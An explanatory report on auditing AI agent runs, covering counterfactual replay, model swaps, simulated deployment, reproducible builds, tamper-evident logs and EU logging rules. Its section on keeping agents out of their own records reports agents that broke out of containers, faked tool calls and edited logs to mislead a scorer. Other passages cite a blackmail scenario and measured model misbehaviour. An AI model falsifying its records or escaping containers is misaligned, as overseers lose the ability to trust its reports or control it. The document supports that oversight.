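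| Placebo history: use harmless text of the same length | A note about delivery times replaces the note about the bank | Whether the amount of text mattered, rather than its content |
| Counterfactual injection: add an error or a summary | The March agent reads the summary written on 9 March | Whether the added text can produce the behaviour |

Earlier experiments suggest these distinctions matter. In one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers moved identical wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory. Changing the source raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. In another, models played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or act selfishly. Replacing most of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. The history was still long, so its length alone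 could not explain the earlier selfishness.

An edit may also have no effect because the auditor's wording is unconvincing. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated at that point. A model may treat its notes differently from its reasoning, but this result is a reason to give the agent a corrected email and have it write the corrected note itself.

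### Editing what the agent sees or undoing what happened

Suppose that in February the agent also entered the new account number in the accounts database. If the auditor deletes only the note, the forks still find the new number in the database. Deleting only the note therefore measures the effect of showing the agent the note, given everything that had already happened, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a direct effect.

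The auditor may instead want to know whether the manufacturer would have paid if the supplier's email had never arrived. This is the total effect of the email, including the change to the database. To measure it, the auditor has to fork the agent from a point before the email arrived, or change the note and the database together. Forking from February is more realistic, but the agent then has to work through three weeks of other tasks, which takes much longer and adds random variation with each task.

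Correcting only the history can also make it contradict the database. A fork might read that the supplier never changed banks and then find an unexplained new account in the database. It might refuse to pay because of this contradiction, which the March agent never faced.

The state an agent inherits from its earlier work can greatly affect how well it performs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers put correct code in place before each task, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. Editing the transcript would not have repaired the code the agents inherited from those changes.

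### Finding the step that decided the outcome

The auditor may not know which part of the run to change. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a tool that tests each step in turn. It has five interventions:

- generate the agent's action again without changing anything else
- replace the action with a chosen one
- replace a tool's result
- edit the history
- switch to another model from that step on

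Regenerating an action shows whether the outcome could still have changed at that step. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote a plan to pay the invoice and then requested the payment. If the auditor regenerates the plan many times, 62% of the runs end in payment. If the auditor keeps the original plan and regenerates only the next action, every run ends in payment. The plan therefore determined the outcome, even though the agent requested the payment in a later step.

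Earlier steps are harder to judge. Generating the memory search again might also lead to payment in about 62% of runs, even if the search made no difference, because the agent then writes a new plan as well. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which generating a new action still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. This identifies the step at which the agent committed to paying, but to find out why, the auditor still has to change the note, the web page or the account check.

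A failure can also require mistakes at two steps. Suppose the harness pays only if the agent both marks the account as verified and requests the payment, and the agent repeats each mistake 30% of the time when it regenerates that step. With both steps as recorded, payment is certain. Regenerating one step lowers the payment rate to 30%, and regenerating both lowers it to 9%. The two mistakes together therefore account for 91 percentage points. Regenerating either step alone lowers the rate by 70 points, so adding the two effects would give an impossible drop of 140 points.

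Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Whichever mistaken step is added first raises the payment rate from 9% to 30%, or 21 points, and the second raises it from 30% to 100%, or 70 points. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so each gets (21 + 70)/2 = 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to the total increase of 91 points.

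Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In one with the same total of 91 points, it gave the two responsible steps 44 and 45 points and an irrelevant third step about zero. These tests show that the calculation works when the cause is known and the environment is simple, but not that the method finds the right cause in a real agent's run. The demonstrations used imitation tools, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper also reports no replay certificate.

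### Continuing with a different model

When the provider has withdrawn the March model, an auditor might restore everything else and continue with its successor. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured what happens when the model changes partway through a run. It did so to test a shortcut in research on routers, programs that choose which model handles each request. Researchers often evaluate routers by joining recorded answers from different models, as if switching models would not have affected the rest of the run.

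Gonuguntla ran coding agents on tasks from SWE-bench Verified about 900 times, using Qwen models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. To fork a run 30% or 70% of the way through, the software repeated the recorded commands in a fresh container, gave the agent the recorded history, and continued with either the same model or the other one. Forks that kept the same model served as controls. All but one of the 11,702 repeated commands returned the same success or error code as before. This is a good sign, but comparing the files or printed output would be a stronger check.

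These are the results for the early forks. The edit distance is 0 if the later commands match the original run exactly and 1 if they have nothing in common:

| Model before and after the fork | Edit distance | Forks that differed at the first new action | Average share of the original's later actions before any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, then small (control) | 0.674 | 35.2% | 27.3% |
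| Small, then large | 0.941 | 73.9% | 3.2% |
| Large, then large (control) | 0.232 | 5.6% | 73.8% |
| Large, then small | 0.895 | 76.7% | 8.0% |

After the model was swapped, the recorded run was nearly useless for predicting what the new model would do. An auditor who continues the March run with a newer model is therefore testing a different agent, probably from its first action.

The control forks also often departed from the original run, although both models ran at temperature zero. Across early and late forks, the small model departed in 90 to 96% of controls and the large model in 50 to 53%. Gonuguntla attributes this to the serving set-ups. The small model used FP8, an 8-bit number format, and the large one used AWQ, a different way of compressing a model's weights. But the models also differed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the format. Without controls, Gonuguntla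 would have overestimated the effect of the swap, especially for the small model.

The swaps' effect on success is less clear. Whether the agent solved the task changed in five swapped forks, across three tasks, and in none of the 359 control forks. But the original runs solved only 0 to 3% of the tasks, partly because the agents had limited memory and at most 50 steps, so the control forks had almost no successes that could turn into failures. This study cannot show whether better agents would recover from a change of direction more often or end with a different result more often.

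### When a fork asks for something nobody recorded

A fork that behaves differently will sooner or later make a request that the original run did not. If the purchasing agent looks up the supplier in a company register for the first time, the auditor has four options:

| Response | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the fork | Nobody invents any data | The forks that changed most are the ones that disappear |
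| Call the live service | The reply is real | The reply reflects today's data, and the call may have real effects |
| Use a test copy | The service can respond to the fork's own changes | The copy may differ from the service as it was in March |
| Have a model simulate the reply | It can handle almost any request | The reply may be plausible but wrong |

Stopping is the most cautious option, but leaving the stopped forks out can bias the results. Suppose 12 of the 50 forks without the note stopped at the company register, 10 paid and 28 refused. If none of the 12 would have paid, the payment rate is 20%. If all 12 would have paid, it is 44%. The rate in the control forks was 62%, so the effect of the note is between 18 and 42 percentage points, before allowing for chance. The auditor can report this range without guessing what the register would have returned.

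A live service is acceptable for a harmless request whose answer has not changed since March, such as the meaning of a bank code, but it is a poor choice for the supplier's current bank details. A test copy is better when the fork changes something and then reads it back, for example by entering a payment and checking the balance. A recording cannot supply the new balance because it contains only the replies to the original requests.

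The auditor must apply the same rules to the control forks as to the altered forks. If the altered forks used a simulated register and the controls used the real one, the difference in payment rates could come from the register rather than the change. The report should state where recorded data ends. *Repair or Resample?* does this by specifying separate guarantees for the part of a run reconstructed using recorded results and the part newly generated after the change.

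### Simulating a model's deployment

OpenAI has used simulated replies on a large scale to predict how a new model will behave before releasing it. The method, published in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, changes the model and keeps the conversation so far. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write another. Model graders then counted several kinds of misbehaviour. This method generates one answer for each of many situations, so it differs from an audit of the March payment, which would generate many answers to the same situation.

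The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, with identifying details removed. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or presenting invented facts as true. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions after the model's release and improvements to the simulation, but before looking at the results from real use. They tested three earlier releases retrospectively.

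In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so for 7. Across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Predicting exact rates was harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were about ten times worse.

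For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was no better than that of a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", where a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers also corrected mistakes in the comparison forecasts after seeing the results, so they do not treat the simulation's advantage over the existing tests as confirmed.

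To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations it had already handled in real use. This works like a control fork, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the simulation can explain a consistent difference. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation environment. Without those errors, the largest remaining one would have been a factor of about 2.5. In an audit, a poor imitation of the tools could therefore distort a payment rate more than a somewhat unrepresentative set of invoices would.

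The researchers then tried the method on coding agents, which depend much more on tools. They used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees with its Codex agent, from a subset for which they had the complete code. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the damage they wanted to predict, so another model, GPT-5.4, imitated the tools. It had four resources:

- the original run, including the tools' replies and any temporary failures
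- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other runs
- read-only access to network services

To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed a classifier based on GPT-5.4 the same conversation with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

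This is strong evidence that the simulated runs looked realistic to that classifier, but weaker evidence that the replies were correct. When "account confirmed" and "account unknown" are both normal replies, a classifier may not be able to tell which one is right, and a wrong reply could decide whether the purchasing agent pays. The network services also return current information, which may have changed since the original run. Simulation is therefore safer for routine replies than for the fact the audit depends on.

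Outside auditors usually lack the private conversations that OpenAI has. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the method with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were useful for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the other kinds. An outsider predicting how often a purchasing agent makes mistakes would need records from purchasing agents, preferably the manufacturer's own.

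## What do reproducible research and reproducible software builds teach?

People were trying to reproduce each other's computations long before agents existed. Many scientists publish the code behind their results, and free software projects let anyone rebuild their programs from source code. Researchers in both fields have measured how often a second attempt gives the same output and what goes wrong when it doesn't.

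### Three terms for getting the same result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, gives badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team reproduces a result if it uses the same set-up, which in computing means the original authors' own code and data. It replicates the result if it uses materials that it developed independently. Repeatability means that a team can get its own result again. All three terms can describe an audit:

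| Term | Team and set-up | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same team, same set-up | The manufacturer measures the restored March agent's payment rate twice and gets about the same figure |
| Reproducibility | Different team, same set-up | An outside auditor gets that figure with the manufacturer's snapshot and test software |
| Replicability | Different team, different set-up | The auditor gets it with its own test invoices, imitation bank and software |

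To replicate the result, the auditor still has to test the March agent, because testing an agent with a different model or memory wouldn't show how the March agent behaves. Replication guards against faults in the test, such as an imitation bank that accepts every payment. The event of 2 March happened only once, so nobody can replicate it. But an auditor can reproduce the manufacturer's replay and compare the trace with independent evidence, such as the bank's statement.

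ACM requires agreement "with stated precision", not identical numbers. *Available Badges*, sysartifacts' guide for computer systems conferences, similarly lets reviewers accept results that fall within a tolerance and support the paper's main claims. A payment rate of 58% could therefore reproduce one of 62% if the auditor had set a suitable tolerance beforehand.

The terms are easy to misread because fields use them differently. Until 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round, and badges from before the change keep their old meaning. The University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* calls research repeatable if other people can re-run it in the same environment, which ACM would call reproducible. Its study of 601 papers applied a weaker standard, checking only whether the code was available and could be built. An audit report that uses any of these words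 should also state who ran the test and what they reused.

### What happened when researchers ran published notebooks

A Jupyter notebook is a file that combines code, explanations and the output the code produced when its author last ran it. This makes it easy to check, because anyone can run the code again and compare the outputs. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, did this automatically for notebooks linked to 3,467 papers:

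| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in the language Python | 22,578 |
| Attempted | 15,817 |
| Required packages installed | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Only 5.6% of the attempted notebooks gave the original results without help. A person could probably have repaired some of the others. The notebooks are also not independent, since about three quarters of those found came from collections of ten or more, where one author's habits could affect them all.

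Most of the failures involved dependencies, the third-party software packages that a notebook needs. Their installation failed for 5,429 notebooks. Samuel and Mietchen could not find out why, but suspect packages that the declared packages depended on. Of the 9,100 notebooks that started and then stopped with an error, 6,588 could not load a package.

Missing data was less common. Another 1,249 notebooks could not open a file, typically because the authors had not shared it or the code looked for it in a folder on their own computer.

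Notebooks can also depend on undeclared state. A notebook's author can run its pieces of code in any order, and the computer keeps their results in memory. If the author deletes the line that defines a value, the rest of the notebook still works until someone restarts it. This may explain some of the 390 notebooks that stopped at an undefined name, though a typo can cause the same error. Similarly, an agent's operator may not notice that a harness works only because of a file or login left over from an earlier task.

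A missing package at least produces an error message. The 324 notebooks that ran to the end but gave different results are more worrying, since nobody would notice the difference without the original output. Only one of them came with a standard list of its dependencies, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that matched. When a notebook had no list, Samuel and Mietchen used a standard collection of packages, whose versions may have differed from the author's. Version differences are a likely cause, but the notebooks' age may also matter, since most of those with different results used Python 3.6 or 2.7, while most of the matching ones used newer versions.

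According to the paper's abstract, all the attempted notebooks had declared their dependencies, but in its results at least 505 of the 1,203 that ran to the end had no declared dependencies.

Samuel and Mietchen also had trouble repeating their own study. They first ran it in 2021, when 5.9% of the notebooks they tried to run gave the original results. For the second run, in 2023, they had to fix their software because some of its dependencies had changed. They also had to exclude some notebooks that ran for days despite a time limit, making network requests that failed.

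### How software builds become reproducible

Most people install programs as files that someone else has built from source code. Reading the source code doesn't protect them if an intruder changes the program during the build, as happened in the attack on the software company SolarWinds. If the build is reproducible, other people can detect such a change by rebuilding the program from the same source code and checking whether the files are identical.

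*Definitions*, from the Reproducible Builds project, which promotes the practice, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified files. The software's authors or distributors decide which parts of the environment matter and which files have to match, usually leaving out by-products such as build logs.

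Dates are a common obstacle to reproducible builds. Many build tools write the current time into the finished program, so two builds a minute apart differ. The usual remedy is to put a fixed time, such as the date of the last change to the source code, in a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which the tools use instead of the clock. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) searched the differences between builds for 2024, the year they did all their rebuilds, and found embedded dates in 14.8% of the non-matching packages they analysed. Dates and the three other causes they could detect automatically together explained only 19.7% of the non-matching packages.

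The result can also change if the order of processing varies between builds. A tool may process files in whatever order the disk lists them. It may also use memory addresses to decide what to do first, and Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that the build tool samurai did this. Sorting the items by name solves the problem. To find such cases, the Reproducible Builds project developed disorderfs, a file system that deliberately varies details such as the order of files.

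Whoever repeats the build also needs the same dependencies. For each package, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, saves a file listing the software versions present during the build. The package manager Nix goes further by running each build in a sandbox that contains only the declared inputs. It stores the result under a hash of those inputs, so changing any input changes the result's name.

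If two files have different hashes, the next step is to find out why. A tool called diffoscope unpacks both files, including any archives inside them, and displays the differences in readable form. The cause may be a date in a manual page or unexplained code.

Finally, someone other than the distributor has to rebuild the software. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) describes a service that uses Debian's saved lists to recreate the original build environments, rebuilds the packages and compares them with the ones Debian distributes. Levsen encourages other people to run their own copies of the service so that users don't have to trust his. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from a software security foundation, explains that several rebuilders can agree on a correct result and treat any deviation as suspect.

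### Recent success rates

In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of the packages built for ordinary 64-bit PCs in Debian's next release were reproducible. The rebuilding service copies the original build conditions as closely as it can, so the figure does not measure how many packages would match under different conditions, which Debian tests separately. The same month, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian had begun to block new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing packages that have stopped being reproducible. Levsen adds that the team can make exceptions.

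Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 historical versions of Nixpkgs, the software collection for Nix. More than 99% could be rebuilt, and between 69% and 91% of the packages in each version were identical to the originals, except in the version from June 2020. Only 6% of the Python packages in that version matched, because an update to Python's standard installer had changed how it compiled code. A change to one shared tool can therefore spoil thousands of results, and an update to an agent's recorder could do the same to an operator's traces.

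A reproducible build may not stay reproducible. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) retested 18,904 versions of Android apps that had been reproducible when F-Droid, a free app store, checked them between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 83% could still be built, and 94% of those builds were identical to the originals, so about 78% were still reproducible. Most of the rest no longer built at all, and missing dependencies caused 76% of those build failures.

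Nix may do better on old software partly because it keeps copies of what its packages need. Malka and colleagues took all their inputs, including source code, from Nix's official store, so they didn't test whether the original download sites still worked. Given the contrast with F-Droid, an agent's operator may help a later audit more by saving copies of the inputs than by removing the last bit of randomness from the software.

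Reproducibility rates are much lower on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic rebuilding tools on popular packages. The rebuilt packages were identical to the published files in 15.4% of cases with one tool and 19.1% with the other. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) points out that PyPI has no defined way of making builds reproducible.

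Dietrich and colleagues therefore also tried a looser comparison, which ignores differences that fixed rules class as harmless. Among rebuilds whose source code matched the published package, 60.2% passed this comparison for one tool and 78.9% for the other. Malka and colleagues argue that their results may make looser standards unnecessary. The findings are compatible because Nix controls the whole build environment and PyPI doesn't. Auditing an agent is usually more like rebuilding a PyPI package, and an auditor will often need to state which differences are acceptable.

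### What a signed statement adds

Rebuilding takes time and may fail, so some distributors also publish signed build provenance. This is a record, signed by the system that built a file, of the file's hash and the source code and instructions used. in-toto provides a common format for these records. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for producing them, with higher levels for build systems that are harder to tamper with.

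A user can use the statement to check that the file came from the expected project and that nobody has replaced it since the build. Cannon notes that recording the tools used in a build also helps if one of them later turns out to have been compromised, because people can find the affected packages even if they can't rebuild them exactly.

The signature does not prove that the statement is true. An intruder who controls the build system can sign an accurate description of the source code and attach it to a malicious program. An independent rebuild from that source code would reveal the difference. Neither method shows that the source code is safe, because a security flaw in it will remain after a perfect rebuild.

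The two methods work well together. According to the September report from Reproducible Builds (2025), services that rebuild software and issue in-toto statements now also publish the keys for checking their signatures. Malka and colleagues want package managers to compare such statements from several independent builders before installing anything, but the infrastructure for this mostly doesn't exist yet.

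The purchasing agent's harness could sign a statement linking the payment request to the versions of the instructions, tools and memory the agent used. The manufacturer would then find it harder to present a different memory later, provided someone else had received the statement in March. The signed statement would not show that the memory was accurate or that the payment was sensible.

### What carries over to agents

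Declaring inputs is just as useful for agents. At the start of each task, the harness could save a list like Debian's, with the version or hash of its code, instructions, tools, permission rules, memory store and search index, and the name of the model. The notebooks show that people forget things when they write such lists, so the auditor should test the list by replaying the run in a sandbox that contains only the listed items. If the harness stops because it can't find, say, a table of supplier names, the list is incomplete.

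The auditor can also borrow the idea behind disorderfs and repeat the replay with a different machine clock, time zone and file order. The requests should still match the trace unless the recorder missed something.

Content hashes also work for agent audits. The manufacturer and the auditor can confirm that they have the same copy of the March memory by comparing two short strings. Independent rebuilding works for the parts of an agent that ordinary software computes, such as a memory that two auditors can each reconstruct from its log. If their results match, a fault in one auditor's tools probably didn't affect them, but both copies will be wrong if the log is wrong.

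The analogy with software builds is weaker for private services. Debian's rebuilders can download the source code of every package they check, but the auditor can't do this for the payment service, the bank or most models, and so can't check their recorded replies by recomputing them.

The purchasing agent's memory can also change with every task, whereas a released version of a program stays the same. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day on 250 days a year, it starts tasks from up to 50,000 different states a year. The manufacturer cannot test every one of those states the way Debian can rebuild each of its packages, and it does not know in advance which states an auditor will ask about.

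The biggest difference from software builds is that an agent's task often has no single correct output. A reproducible build has only one result, so a rebuilder can be suspicious of a file that doesn't match, but two re-runs of an agent may differ by chance even without tampering. With downloadable weights and a server that gives bit-identical answers, an auditor could check whether a recorded answer came from the model. That check wouldn't show whether the answer was correct, because the restored agent could make the same mistake every time, such as paying the fraudulent invoice in the same words in a hundred re-runs.

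### Two criteria for a coding agent's run

Coding agents are a better fit for the analogy, because they mostly change files and run commands. One definition, which extends the ideas behind reproducible builds and notebooks, calls a coding agent's run reproducible if it meets two criteria:

- Edit criterion: starting from the version of the code saved before the session, the agent's recorded edits produce exactly the files that were saved afterwards.
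- Command criterion: the agent's recorded commands, run again in the same folder, print exactly the same output, including any error messages.

Suppose the manufacturer has a coding agent add the rule about phone calls to its payment function. The run has five steps, and an employee then saves the result in the code repository:

| Step | Recorded action | Recorded output | Output when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
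| 1 | Command: find the payment function | Line 41 | Line 41 |
| 2 | Edit: refuse a new account unless someone has logged a call | None | None |
| 3 | Edit: add a file with two tests | None | None |
| 4 | Command: run the tests | 2 passed in 0.31s | 2 passed in 0.28s |
| 5 | Command: tidy the layout of the code | 1 file changed | 1 file changed |

This run fails the command criterion because the tests took a slightly different amount of time. It also fails the edit criterion. The agent ran the tidying program in step 5 as a command, so repeating only the edits leaves out the program's changes to some line breaks. Neither failure is evidence that anyone did anything wrong.

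An auditor with the same version of the tidying program could reproduce the saved files by repeating the edits and commands together in their original order. The order also matters for the command criterion. If the agent had also run the tests before step 2 and one had failed, that test would pass when the auditor repeated the command in the finished folder.

People who work on reproducible builds would change the tool so that it no longer prints the test times. The manufacturer can do this for future runs, but the March recording will always contain "0.31s". The auditor can report a strict failure and explain it, or ignore test times under a rule stated in the report.

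Meeting the edit criterion shows that the recorded edits account for the saved code. If an employee had added another account number to the payment function before saving it, without recording the change, the files would not match. A match does not prove that the agent made the edits, since someone could write a false log containing them. Ruling that out requires a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and some assurance that it was accurate when first written.

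The criteria are much less useful for the purchasing agent. Its most important action was a request to a bank, which changed no files on the manufacturer's machines, so there is nothing to check under the edit criterion. The auditor would have to send the €18,400 again to apply the command criterion literally.

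## Who keeps the records, and why should an outsider trust them?

The manufacturer keeps the log of the March payment and may have a financial reason to prefer one explanation of what went wrong. It probably bears the loss if its own software failed, but it may be able to claim the money back if the payment service wrongly confirmed the account. An outside auditor therefore needs evidence from other parties and a way to tell whether anyone has changed the log since 2 March.

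### Who holds what

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of evidence for investigating an agent: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. For the purchasing agent, four groups hold parts of this:

| Holder | What it holds | What an outside auditor can normally get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests received and answers returned, hidden reasoning, change logs, weights | Published documentation, and the manufacturer's own requests if the provider still has them |
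| Manufacturer, which deploys the agent | Harness code, instructions, trace, memory store, accounts | Nearly everything, if the manufacturer cooperates |
| Bank, payment service and other tool operators | Their own logs, data and internal rules | Public documentation, bank statements, and replies that the manufacturer saved |
| Employees who use the agent | Their instructions, account settings and the permissions they gave | Whatever they volunteer |

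Even a complete activity log can omit something a user knows. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent operating a browser, whose screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

The provider's copy of the March requests is useful because the manufacturer cannot edit it. If it matches the trace, the auditor can be fairly confident about what the model received. The bank's statement confirms the amount and the account. Neither record covers the memory search, which ran on the manufacturer's own machine.

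But the provider may soon delete its copy. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under that default, an auditor starting work on 23 March would have nine days to request the records. Some approved customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported an incident.

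Negotiating access after an incident takes time. The company Irregular builds environments for testing AI models' hacking skills, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* recommends agreeing in advance on rules for sharing transcripts.

### Detecting a changed log

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Suppose the log of the payment has three entries:

- e₁: the memory search returned the February note
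- e₂: the payment service replied that the account belongs to the supplier
- e₃: the agent paid €18,400

The logging software computes a hash for each entry, and includes the previous hash in the calculation:

h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

That evening, the manufacturer sends h₃ to someone outside the company. If an employee later changes e₂ to "account unknown", h₂ comes out differently, so h₃ does too and no longer matches the outside copy. Deleting e₂ has the same effect.

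Without the outside copy, the employee could change e₂ and recalculate the later hashes to produce a new valid chain. Deleting only e₃ would also leave a valid, shorter chain. Even with that copy, anyone who controls the log can rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent outside the company, so a company that sends one each night leaves up to a day of entries unprotected.

To check a hash chain, the auditor needs every entry. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one entry without seeing the rest. The software hashes the entries separately and then combines the hashes in pairs:

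a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃)
d = H(a, b)
root = H(d, c)

The manufacturer sends the root to the outside party. To prove later that e₂ was in the log, it gives the auditor e₂, a and c. The auditor calculates b, then d, then the root, and compares the result with the outside copy. In a log of a million entries, this takes only about 20 extra hashes. An outsider could guess a short entry, such as an account number, and confirm the guess by hashing it. To prevent this, the software can add a secret random value to each entry before hashing.

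Neither method can reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent checked the account twice and the recorder missed one check, the three-entry chain would still be valid. Nor can either method detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, just as a signed record of a software build can contain a false statement.

### Keeping the agent out of its own record

An agent that can write to its audit log may put false entries in it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that many of the agents had also studied how to falsify their own transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check the transcripts to see whether they had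 solved their tasks in the intended way.

About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked tool calls. Some agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that executes commands. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command ran instead. A hash chain over this transcript would pass every check. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out subtler cases.

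Agents also found they could edit or delete logs inside their containers. Those edits did little harm because OpenAI kept the main transcripts elsewhere. The purchasing agent's recorder should likewise run outside the agent's container, with credentials the agent cannot use. A separate log can still receive false reports from a compromised tool, so the recorder should also observe actions at a point the agent does not control, such as the host machine. The agent can supply explanations, but the recorder should label them as the agent's statements.

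The agents' messages to each other were harder to verify. By 19 July, the agents had administrator rights on a cluster running the software they used as a message board, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered them, but could not be sure. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the messages to an outside party each day, METR could have checked whether the earlier ones had been changed.

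### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or to assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not require enough detail for a replay.

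These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act to postpone them. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the logging articles. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

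Article 73, on serious incidents, is in a different chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The article is therefore formally in force, but its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

Under Article 73, the company that supplies a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company can send an incomplete report first.

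The company must also investigate. Under the rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. Even questioning a live agent can change its memory, so an investigator could make such a change by accident. Questioning a restored copy is safer.

The limit applies to investigations, so it does not clearly cover an agent's routine work. The clean-up that merged the February note destroyed evidence even though it was not part of an investigation. An operator that learns of an incident should suspend such clean-ups, whether or not this provision requires it.

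Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty already applies.

The purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, since paying suppliers is not among the uses the Act lists. The manufacturer would have to keep records mainly because of accounting law and its contracts, which usually cover the invoice and the payment but not the text the model read.

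### Full records and privacy

A complete trace of the payment contains the names and emails of the supplier's staff, and possibly confidential prices. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as data needed for a legal claim. The manufacturer could therefore keep records of a disputed payment for longer, but it would struggle to justify keeping every trace forever in case someone wants an audit.

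Four ways of limiting the exposure have different effects on replay:

| Method | Effect on replay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Works if the harness only passes the hidden value along, but may fail if it has to compare or calculate with it | In a re-run, the model reads a placeholder and may respond differently |
| Encryption with destroyable keys | Exact until someone destroys the key, then impossible wherever the replay needs the lost data | Unencrypted copies may survive elsewhere |
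| Short retention | Exact until the deadline, then impossible | People may discover the problem too late |
| Inspection on the holder's premises | Can be exact, if the holder provides everything needed | Other people cannot repeat the inspection |

Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted logs for incident reports and fuller ones for investigators. Redaction changes an entry's hash, so an auditor can no longer check the entry against the original root. The manufacturer can avoid this by hashing each field separately. The auditor can then verify the amount and the time while the supplier's contact details stay hidden.

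The manufacturer can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and calculate the log's hashes from the encrypted entries. If a supplier's employee asks for erasure, the manufacturer destroys that person's key. The data becomes unreadable in the log and in every backup, but the hash chain remains valid. If that data includes the email behind the February note, though, nobody can use the log to check whether the agent summarised the email correctly.

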